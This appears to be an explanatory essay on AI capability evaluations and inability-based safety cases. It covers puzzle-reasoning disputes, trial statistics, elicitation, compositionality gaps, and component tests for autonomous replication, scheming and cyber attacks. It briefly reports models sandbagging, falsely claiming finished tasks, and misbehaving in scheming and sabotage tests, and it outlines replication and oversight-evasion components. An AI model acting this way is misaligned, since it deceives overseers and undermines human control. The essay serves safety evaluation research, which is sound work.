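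Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can compare two quantities by showing it a photograph of two jars of sweets. If the model picks the wrong jar, it may be unable to compare quantities, or it may have misperceived the photograph or misunderstood which jar was on the left. Giving it the two numbers in writing would rule out the last two explanations. Evaluators can often find the cause of a failure by changing one demand of the test at a time in this way.

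Good performance can also be misleading. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better. The models may have done better on the 2024 competition because some of its questions were in their training data.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, wanted to avoid that problem, so they tested models on puzzles whose size they could vary.

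- In the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, the player may move only one disc at a time and never onto a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue counters on a line swap sides, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
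- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" reports tests on four puzzles of models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers analysed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, using a program to check every move. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most of them had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The paper concludes that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

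In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the results devastating for language models and thought they showed that such models were very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but nobody concludes from this that those people can't reason.

Lawsen (2025) argued in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the tests were at fault. Lawsen credits most of the writing to Claude Opus. The comment's clearest objection is that some River Crossing puzzles have no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't get across, so every answer to those puzzles counted as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs,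 which takes only 11 crossings. A conventional program could have shown that the dropped puzzles were impossible before anyone gave them to a model.

Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 discs takes 40,950 tokens and the one for 13 takes 81,910, while the limit for most of the models was 64,000. This explains failures with 13 or more discs, which Shojaee and colleagues also removed. But the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early to avoid long answers, and quotes a model's output to that effect. This can't be the whole explanation either, because with eight discs the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list.

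The Blocks World instructions required the fewest possible moves, but the checking program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one it was graded on.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. A better test might be to add an unfamiliar rule that makes the textbook program fail, then ask for a new program.

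### Occasional mistakes can look like a collapse

Some of the results have a simple explanation that doesn't involve a missing component. Suppose a system knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but gets each move wrong 1% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of writing a perfect list of m moves is 0.99ᵐ.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
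| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Accuracy falls to nearly zero at around the size where the real models failed, even though the system is equally good at every move. Including the method in the prompt wouldn't help this system, because it already has the method.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the mistakes came from randomness in how models choose tokens. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still failed on larger puzzles. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes even when it doesn't choose tokens randomly.

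But occasional mistakes can't explain every failure. A system that got 99% of moves right would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples.

The results support the claim that these models couldn't reliably write out hundreds of correct moves under the test conditions, but they don't show that the models lacked a general ability to reason. Even the narrower claim may not apply to other models. In comments under Marcus's article, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight discs, and another reported a success with nine. These reports are anecdotal, but one real success would show that a model can sometimes solve a puzzle of that size.

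Whether an evaluator should allow programs depends on the capability in question. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning. But an evaluator who wants to show that a system lacks a capability would be mistaken to exclude a tool that the system will have when people use it.

### What a run of failures rules out

Even when a test is fair, a system that fails every time may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

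p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system that succeeds 9.5% of the time would fail 30 trials in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. At 95% confidence, 30 straight failures therefore rule out only success rates above 9.5%.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model fails every trial, the highest success rate that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues had 25 answers per puzzle size, so even where a model got every answer wrong, they couldn't rule out a success rate of 11% (the approximation gives 12%).

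An 11% success rate is poor for accounting work but may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a system can guess its way into an account 9.5% of the time, and can tell immediately whether it worked, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.905¹⁰) of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. Before choosing the number of trials, an evaluator therefore has to decide how many attempts an attacker could make.

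The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that matter. If a model always chooses the most probable token, 30 runs of the same prompt will produce nearly the same answer, which amounts to one trial. We also learn very little about other computers from 30 attempts to break into the same one.

If a task is too hard for a model to complete in a practical number of trials, evaluators can split it into stages and test each separately. Suppose a task has five stages, and the model completes each one half the time when it starts from a correct result of the previous stage. Its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A model with that success rate has a 39% chance of failing 30 full attempts in a row, so testing only the full task could easily miss the capability. The estimate can be wrong, though, if the model's own results are harder to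 continue from than the ones the evaluators supplied, or if the model can do the task in a way that skips some stages.

### Elicitation

More trials don't help if the evaluators are asking in the wrong way. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. An elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did in a test and what it could have done with better elicitation.

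The method of choosing tokens can greatly affect a model's measured performance. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy in Blocks World collapsed at four blocks. With ordinary random sampling, it didn't collapse until 30 blocks. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, the model failed under the first setting but reached 18.2% accuracy with random sampling. An evaluator who used only the first setting, a natural choice because it makes results easy to repeat, would have badly underestimated the model.

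Letting a model write out its reasoning can also make a large difference, as it did for the largest Qwen3 model on short lists of rearrangements. Lawsen succeeded by changing the form of the answer, asking for a program instead of a list of moves.

Elicitation doesn't always improve performance. Giving the models the solution method made no clear difference in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, which suggests that the difficulty was something other than finding the method. A model may also underperform on purpose.

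*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends using the best available scaffolds, repeatedly finding and fixing the system's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples where possible. Fine-tuning is especially informative because if a model has trained on many correct solutions and still fails at new problems of exactly the same kind, poor prompting is unlikely to be the reason.

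This only works if the examples come from a person or system at least as good at the task as the model could be. Otherwise, the model may learn to do the task badly. Tasks with many steps are also harder to cover, because after a few steps of its own the model may be in a situation that none of the examples included, for instance if it made a mistake that the experts who wrote them never made.

Comparing models in the same family can also reveal gaps. If larger models have usually done better on a task and the newest one suddenly does worse, evaluators should suspect the test before concluding that the model has lost the ability. The comparison works best when the models differ only in size and computing power, and it is less reliable for abilities that appear suddenly.

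### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Since evaluators can't try every prompt and tool, some researchers conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound.

Inability arguments in safety cases depend on upper bounds on what the system can do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* explicitly assumes that either elicitation brings performance close to the system's maximum, or evaluators know how to extrapolate from the performance they saw, for example from how much elicitation has improved in the past. It also describes the science of elicitation as nascent and says that the best techniques change quickly.

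The sceptics are right that no finite set of failed tests proves a general inability, but safety cases don't need such proof. Engineers give bridges a maximum load without testing every possible lorry, because they understand how bridges fail and leave a safety margin. An evaluator can similarly claim that a model with particular tools, a fixed budget and a limited number of attempts will succeed less than 1% of the time. Three hundred failed trials can support this claim if the elicitation in them was about as good as anything users will manage.

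That last condition is a forecast, and it is the one evaluators have the least information about. They don't have the engineer's understanding of how the system fails, so they have to rely on the margin. The Blocks World result suggests that the margin may need to be wider than a factor of two. If an evaluator had seen DeepSeek-R1 fail at four blocks and declared it unable to handle eight, changing one sampling setting would have been enough to prove the verdict wrong.

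## How much a weak or missing component shows

Tests rarely show that a component is completely absent. More often, the system succeeds at it some of the time, and the evaluator isn't certain that the capability requires the component or that the system lacks it. The argument can still be useful then, but its conclusion has to include numbers.

### Doubt about the premises

An evaluator who is 90% confident that a task requires a component and 90% confident that the system lacks it should be at least 80% confident that the system can't do the task. This conclusion can be false only if at least one of the two premises is false, and the chance of that is at most 10% + 10% = 20%. If the premises are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

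These figures are minimums, because a system can fail for reasons the argument doesn't mention, just as a vehicle with a battery still can't drive without wheels.

The calculation also assumes that the component means the same thing in both premises. If someone uses the strict definition of a global workspace to claim that the system lacks one, and the loose definition to claim that the capability requires one, the conclusion doesn't follow, however confident they are in each premise.

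Confidence in a conclusion falls as the number of premises grows. The proxy-task argument in *Safety Cases* has six premises. Being 95% confident in each guarantees an evaluator only 70% confidence in the conclusion, or 74% if the premises are independent. To guarantee 99%, an evaluator equally confident in all six would have to be more than 99.8% confident in each.

### One weak step

Suppose an AI system has to complete five steps to buy concert tickets on a website, and an evaluator has measured how often it completes each one.

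| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Find the right concert | 90% |
| Choose seats within the buyer's budget | 80% |
| Fill in the buyer's details | 95% |
| Enter the card details before the site releases the seats | 60% |
| Solve a picture puzzle designed to keep out bots | 10% |

The system can't buy tickets more often than it solves the puzzle, so its overall success rate is at most 10%. This limit holds however the steps affect each other. If they are independent, the rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 4%. The rate could reach 10% if the system solves puzzles only on simple websites where it also gets everything else right, or be zero if every attempt in which it solves the puzzle fails at another step.

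Suppose the evaluator overlooked a substitute for the last step: the system can send the puzzle to the buyer, who solves it half the time. If the system can use both methods, the last step succeeds in at most 10% + 50% = 60% of purchases. The card step also succeeds 60% of the time, so the limit on the whole task rises from 10% to 60%. If all the outcomes are independent, overall success rises from about 4% to about 23%.

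An evaluator can include in the estimate the chance that such a substitute exists. If that chance is 10%, the limit on the system's expected success rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. Even if the system could never solve a puzzle itself, the limit would be 0.1 × 50% = 5%. More precise tests of its puzzle-solving can't bring the limit below 5%. For that, the evaluator would have to look for other ways past the puzzle.

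### Retries

A website that rejects a wrong answer may simply offer another puzzle. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the system solves at least one of 20 puzzles with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

With 20 attempts at the puzzle and one at every other step, overall success rises from about 4% to about 36%. Entering the card details in time, which the system does in only 60% of attempts, then replaces the puzzle as the weakest step.

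Repeated attempts help only if the system finds out whether each answer was right and a wrong answer does little harm. If the website blocks the buyer after three wrong answers, the chance of solving a puzzle falls to 27%. The attempts also have to be independent. If the system always solves the puzzles on one website in ten and never solves those on the others, 20 attempts on the same website are no better than one.

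Retrying helps less when nobody can recognise a success. If a system writes 20 different answers to a historical question, one of them may be right, but a user who can't tell which one will be no better off.

Whether or not attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is at most n times the chance of success in one. If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds less than 0.05% of the time, the chance of solving it within 20 attempts is therefore below 1%. Showing such a low success rate by testing would take about 6,000 failures in a row at 95% confidence, so a component can be too strong for a verdict of inability even if it has never worked in a test.

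### Small improvements and sudden rises

When a task has many required steps, a modest improvement in all of them can greatly improve the result. This table assumes ten independent steps, all with the same success rate.

| Success rate at each step | Success rate at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An evaluator who saw the success rate per step rise from 80% to 95% might call the improvement gradual, but the system would be more than five times as likely to finish the task. Improving the wrong steps helps much less. In the ticket example, making the first four steps perfect would raise overall success only from about 4% to 10%.

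*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports a sudden rise of this kind in small image generators. The researchers trained the models on simple pictures of circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data included only four of the eight combinations, and a small blue triangle differed from each of those four in at least two properties.

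The models learned rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the training data, but they learned colour slowly because most of the training pictures were red. They suddenly began to produce small blue triangles around the 40th pass. The researchers scored shape, size and colour separately, and progress looked smooth when they added the scores but sudden when they multiplied them.

Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as this product, so some of the suddenness comes from how they scored the pictures. The product is still the right measure for someone who needs a small blue triangle, since a small red one won't do. But a sharp rise in it doesn't mean everything inside the model changed at once. Here the delay came mostly from one component, colour. In a further test on photographs of faces, the researchers found only part of this pattern.

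They also give a simple mathematical model of how long such a capability takes to appear. Suppose a task requires n abilities, and at each training step the system has probability p of learning any ability it still lacks. If it learns them independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a system has a 5% chance of learning each missing ability at each step, it needs 14 steps for at least an even chance of having one particular ability. It needs 53 steps for an even chance of having all ten abilities on a list of ten, and 97 for all of a hundred. The required time grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities, because the system learns them in parallel. A long list of missing components is therefore weaker evidence that a capability is far off than it might seem. The result would be different if some abilities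 were much harder to learn than others, or if the system had to learn them in order.

### Whether other strengths can compensate

Each step discussed so far has been required, but in many tasks strength in one component can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, someone who often forgets appointments can keep a careful diary. But good spatial reasoning won't let someone drive a car if they have never learned to work the controls. Psychologists call a scoring method compensatory if it lets strengths offset weaknesses.

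Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula that covers both cases. For each ability that a question requires, they subtract the level the question demands from the system's level. The difference is a margin, which is positive if the system has more of the ability than it needs. If a question requires K abilities with margins m₁, …, m_K, they combine the margins into a single score:

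z = α − (1/τ) × log[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

Here α is a constant, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number τ controls how much the abilities can compensate for each other. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary average. As τ grows, the formula approaches the smallest margin, so only the weakest ability matters. Between these extremes, the formula is a soft minimum.

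For example, suppose a question requires two abilities and α is zero. The system falls short on one, with a margin of −2, and is strong on the other.

| Rule | Chance if the other margin is 4 | Chance if the other margin is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73% | 99% |
| Soft minimum (τ = 1) | 21% | 21% |
| Minimum | 12% | 12% |

Under the average, enough strength in one ability makes up for any weakness in the other. Under the soft minimum, that strength can add at most (log K)/τ (about 0.69 in this example) to the smallest margin. The choice of rule therefore largely determines whether a weak component is evidence of inability.

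Prunty and colleagues applied the formula to six AI systems and 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question required each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities because the ratings for them didn't agree reliably, and merged the other 16 into eight.

They chose τ = 1 after simulating 20 agents with known abilities. They used the formula to generate the agents' answers, then tried to recover the abilities from those answers. The mean correlation between the true and recovered abilities was 0.79 with averaging, 0.84 with τ = 1, and slightly higher with τ = 2. However, τ = 1 gave the highest correlation for the least accurately recovered ability.

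This doesn't show that real tasks follow the soft minimum, because the answers were generated with the same formula used to explain them. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tests on real tasks to future work.

Some of the estimates for real systems also look odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 45% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet the model estimated a much higher level of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its estimates of object permanence were strongly correlated with its estimates of other abilities, so it may not have separated them well.

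The researchers surveyed 410 employees to find out which abilities different kinds of work require. Each employee picked five important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The researchers then scored each system with a weighted geometric mean, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones more than the soft minimum does. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 activities, but nobody checked whether it did them best.

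These points measure how important a capability is, not whether the job requires it. Employees rarely chose object permanence, and Prunty and colleagues suggest that this is because people don't notice using it. A warehouse worker who forgot that a box existed whenever it was out of sight would have serious trouble doing the job, but this problem would barely lower a score based on the survey. The score can also overstate a weakness, because other software could keep track of hidden objects for the system. It is therefore better suited to choosing which systems to try than to concluding that one can't do a job.

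### Having the parts without the whole

Okawa and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that a system can do a task once it has learned every part. Later experiments with language models show that this can be false even for tasks with only two parts. A model may correctly answer separate questions about who wrote a book and when that author was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author.

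In 2022, Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong among those whose steps it can answer separately. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the gap didn't shrink as GPT-3 models grew, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations of them.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. In one example, a model was given the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and had to answer 1971, the year its author, John Boyne, was born.

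| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, while the other models had to answer immediately. Reasoning probably helped, but Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that o4-mini is proprietary, so it is hard to know why it did better. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) also found that models failed up to 18% of two-step questions despite answering both parts correctly.

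An evaluator who tested only the two facts would conclude that these models could answer the combined question. But the task also requires using the answer to one step as the input to the next. Evaluators can easily leave this off a list of required components because people who know both facts rarely have trouble with it.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented facts. Some of these facts also appeared in two-step training questions, while others appeared only on their own. The model learned all the facts, but it learned to answer new two-step questions only when the second fact was one it had already used in two-step questions. Otherwise it did no better than chance, even after much longer training.

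The lower layers of the network looked up the first fact correctly, and the upper layers then had to look up the second. But when a fact had appeared in training only on its own, the lower layers had always looked it up, so the upper layers had learned only to pass on the answer. The model had stored the second fact but couldn't use it in the upper layers, where it was needed. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that information went through the same layers twice, the model could answer all the types of two-step question they tested.

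Larger models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. One test gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked a question that required combining two of the statements. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained only the test, but mostly lost this advantage when it also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

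These models had only been through their initial training, and Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning in the training data from an early stage. The result doesn't show that language models in general can't combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* describes tests of much more capable models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Opus 4 answered about half as many two-step questions correctly as Gemini but only about a fifth as many three-step questions, roughly as one would expect if each added step multiplied its disadvantage.

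A model can also do the task without using one of the parts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a Llama model for the intermediate answer. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director's name. Their method could have missed the name, but the model may have gone straight from the film to the year.

Shortcuts can make the requirement premise false, because a model may answer a question without the component it seems to require. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" simply because her name and that country often appear together in its training data. If it did, an evaluator who concluded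 that it couldn't answer because it didn't know her birth year would be wrong. Yang and colleagues exclude questions for which the name and the answer might have appeared together in training. That makes sense for studying how models reason, but an evaluator arguing that a model can't answer a question has to count shortcuts too.

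## Component tests for dangerous capabilities

Overlooking a shortcut matters more when the capability is dangerous, because a developer may release a system it wrongly believes is harmless. Evaluators have nevertheless relied on component tests for some of the most worrying capabilities: systems copying themselves across the internet, scheming against their developers and helping people attack computer networks. In biology, a laboratory trial has checked how much the knowledge models show in written tests helps beginners do practical work.

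### Autonomous replication

A system that can replicate autonomously can set up working copies of itself on other computers and keep them running without human help. Letting a system try this on the real internet could cause the very problem that evaluators want to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the components instead. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used a modified form of fault-tree analysis to work out what replication requires, and arrived at four components:

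- obtaining a copy of its own weights
- obtaining the money or computing power to run more copies
- installing itself on new computers
- keeping access to those computers and avoiding human control for long periods

The institute then divided each component into narrower skills until they were small enough to test, which produced 20 families of tests. The institute's summary lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. The tests ran in an isolated environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

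Seven models took the tests. One score was a model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On this measure, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of them scores 50%, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. This generous measure suits an argument that a system lacks a capability, because a system that can retry needs to succeed only once.

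The models failed completely at the kind of identity check banks use. They also struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch and to get weights past more realistic protections. The institute concluded that the models could not yet perform every component of replication. Its general rule is that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It doesn't claim that passing every test means a model can replicate.

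A system needs the four main components almost as surely as a vehicle needs energy. A model can't run without its weights and a computer, however it gets them. It is less certain that a system needs each of the narrower skills. Failing an identity check makes it hard to open a bank account, but the models were good at handling cryptocurrency and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. A human accomplice could also pass the check for the system. A system therefore lacks the resources component only if it fails at every way of getting resources. The institute's rule doesn't account for this if it means that failing any one task is enough.

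Getting weights past protections isn't always necessary either, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

Some failures did not clearly show inability. Models occasionally claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing they were in a simulation, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious.

The failures at setting up lasting copies are better evidence, because it is harder to think of a substitute for that skill. They made the verdict reasonable for the seven models, but the institute expected part of it to become outdated quickly. Better image generators had come out since its tests, and it predicted that later models would do much better at the identity check.

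In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. Its tests are simplified versions of those steps, and even the best models remained weak at installing copies and keeping them running.

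An overall success rate doesn't show how close a system is to being able to replicate. A rate of 64% across 11 task families could come from perfect scores on seven and complete failure on four. A system with those scores still can't replicate if any of the four missing skills is essential, but it may already be able to if all four have substitutes.

### Scheming

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise the two main premises:

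1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI system needs both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines situational awareness as a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it operates in, and stealth as its ability to get around basic oversight. The harms Google has in mind are the sabotage of code, research and decisions.

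For situational awareness, Phuong and colleagues cited earlier work by others. For stealth, they compared AI systems with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as good at hiding as those employees.

A verdict that a model lacks a capability is more reliable when it rests on two missing components, because the absence of either is enough. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that severe harm requires stealth and that the model lacks it, and equally confident about situational awareness. The evaluator should then be at least 80% confident that the model can't cause severe harm, or 96% confident if the two judgements are independent. They probably aren't, because both requirements come from the same account of how harm would happen, and a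 poor scaffold could lower the scores on both sets of tests.

Google later ran the tests on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, giving it 50 attempts. In one stealth challenge, the model works as a customer-support agent and can get more done by breaking rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one situational-awareness challenge, the model has to notice that its settings are preventing it from finishing a task. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model lacked the competence to significantly undermine human control.

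A model that solves some of the challenges evidently has some stealth and situational awareness, so a judgment that it lacks the dangerous capability has to rest on it having too little of them to cause severe harm. Google describes this testing as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Whether a score of 1 out of 4 is low enough therefore depends on how much stealth severe harm requires.

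Barrett and colleagues, a group of outside reviewers, dispute that it requires as much skill at hiding as the most skilled humans have. They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident involved any skill at hiding. In both, ordinary controls failed to stop a change made through a privileged channel.

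CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose losses fall short of Barrett and colleagues' own threshold for severe financial losses, which is $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, so nobody had a harmful intention to conceal. A scheming model would have to get a deliberate fault past the people who check its work, but it might have to do so only once, and the fault could look like an ordinary mistake. That would take some stealth, but probably much less than a long campaign of sabotage.

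They also question the evidence for the two requirements. They call the comparison with employees an "intuitive analogy" and say Phuong and colleagues don't support it with worked examples or data. In their view, the sources on situational awareness show at most that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that severe harm requires a particular minimum level of it.

Some evidence for Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't depend on either requirement. Outside testers gave the model tasks that involved sabotaging AI research. It did better than earlier Gemini models but didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps. These tasks test one of the harms more directly, but the model's inconsistency offers limited reassurance if a single success could do serious damage.

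According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google judged that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also too inconsistent to qualify, even though the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on misalignment and machine-learning research, including some impressive results. The commentary criticizes Google for publishing only a summary.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since set a formal threshold based on the two components. A model reaches it if it has enough of both that, without further precautions, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk and may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds. If situational awareness and mediocre stealth were enough for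 serious harm, a model could be dangerous without triggering these assessments.

The assessments may also consider what a model tends to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester acted as a red team. Low rates like these can support a claim that a model is unlikely to scheme, but not that it is unable to.

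### Cyber attacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives developers a template for arguing that a system is too weak at cyber attacks to pose an unacceptable risk. It does not assess a particular model. A developer would fill in the template as follows.

1. Separate known kinds of attack from new ones.
2. For the known kinds, list ways in which the system could help, each with an attacker, a method and a target.
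3. Choose proxy tasks for each one, and set a score that would indicate danger.
4. Show that the system scores below this level and that the evaluators got the best out of it.

In one worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The system counts as too capable if its help raises this person's performance to at least that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are two sets of exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

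Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail.

| Claim in the argument | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|
| The developer will notice and stop new kinds of attack | Harm may happen too fast, and the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw the system |
| The list of known risks is adequate | Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security |
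| The proxy tasks represent the real capability | Evaluators may have incentives to choose tasks that the system does badly, and skills may combine in ways that separate scores miss |
| The evaluators got the best out of the system | Other people may keep improvements secret or have better training data |
| The system isn't underperforming on purpose | Fine-tuning may fail to bring out a hidden ability |

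For the first row, the template relies on monitoring the system after its release rather than on showing inability, because nobody can list the components of an attack that nobody has thought of. If the system's weights are published, withdrawing it may be impossible, since people can copy it and pass it on.

For known attacks, the template recommends testing the easiest harmful scenarios first. If a system can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI systems, which is doubtful given how uneven AI systems' abilities are.

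The proxy tasks raise a similar problem. Goemans and colleagues describe them as tasks on which performance correlates with the capability of concern, but the capability may not require doing well on them. A system might do badly at exercises in finding software flaws and still help an attacker by writing convincing emails. The template treats such emails as a separate risk, so it covers them only if the developer remembers to include that risk.

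A developer could easily have made an argument like the one in the worked example for the models of 2023. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models in late 2023 completed under 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed about half on average, and one model had completed some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience. A real apprentice might also complete half the tasks or more, but a developer could no longer take the absence premise for granted.

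The institute also found evidence of the problem listed in the table's fourth row. Two weeks of intensive work on one model's instructions, tools and surrounding structure raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points.

An inability argument can lose its support when a model passes the component tests, as Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show. Google studied real attacks and identified four skills they required: gathering information, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. It tested these skills with challenges that each covered a single difficult task. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them the intended way.

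Google then relied on 13 harder challenges that simulated entire multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. The model had most of the tested skills but couldn't combine them, so the argument no longer depended on a missing component. The failure is similar to that of models that know two facts but can't answer a question that combines them.

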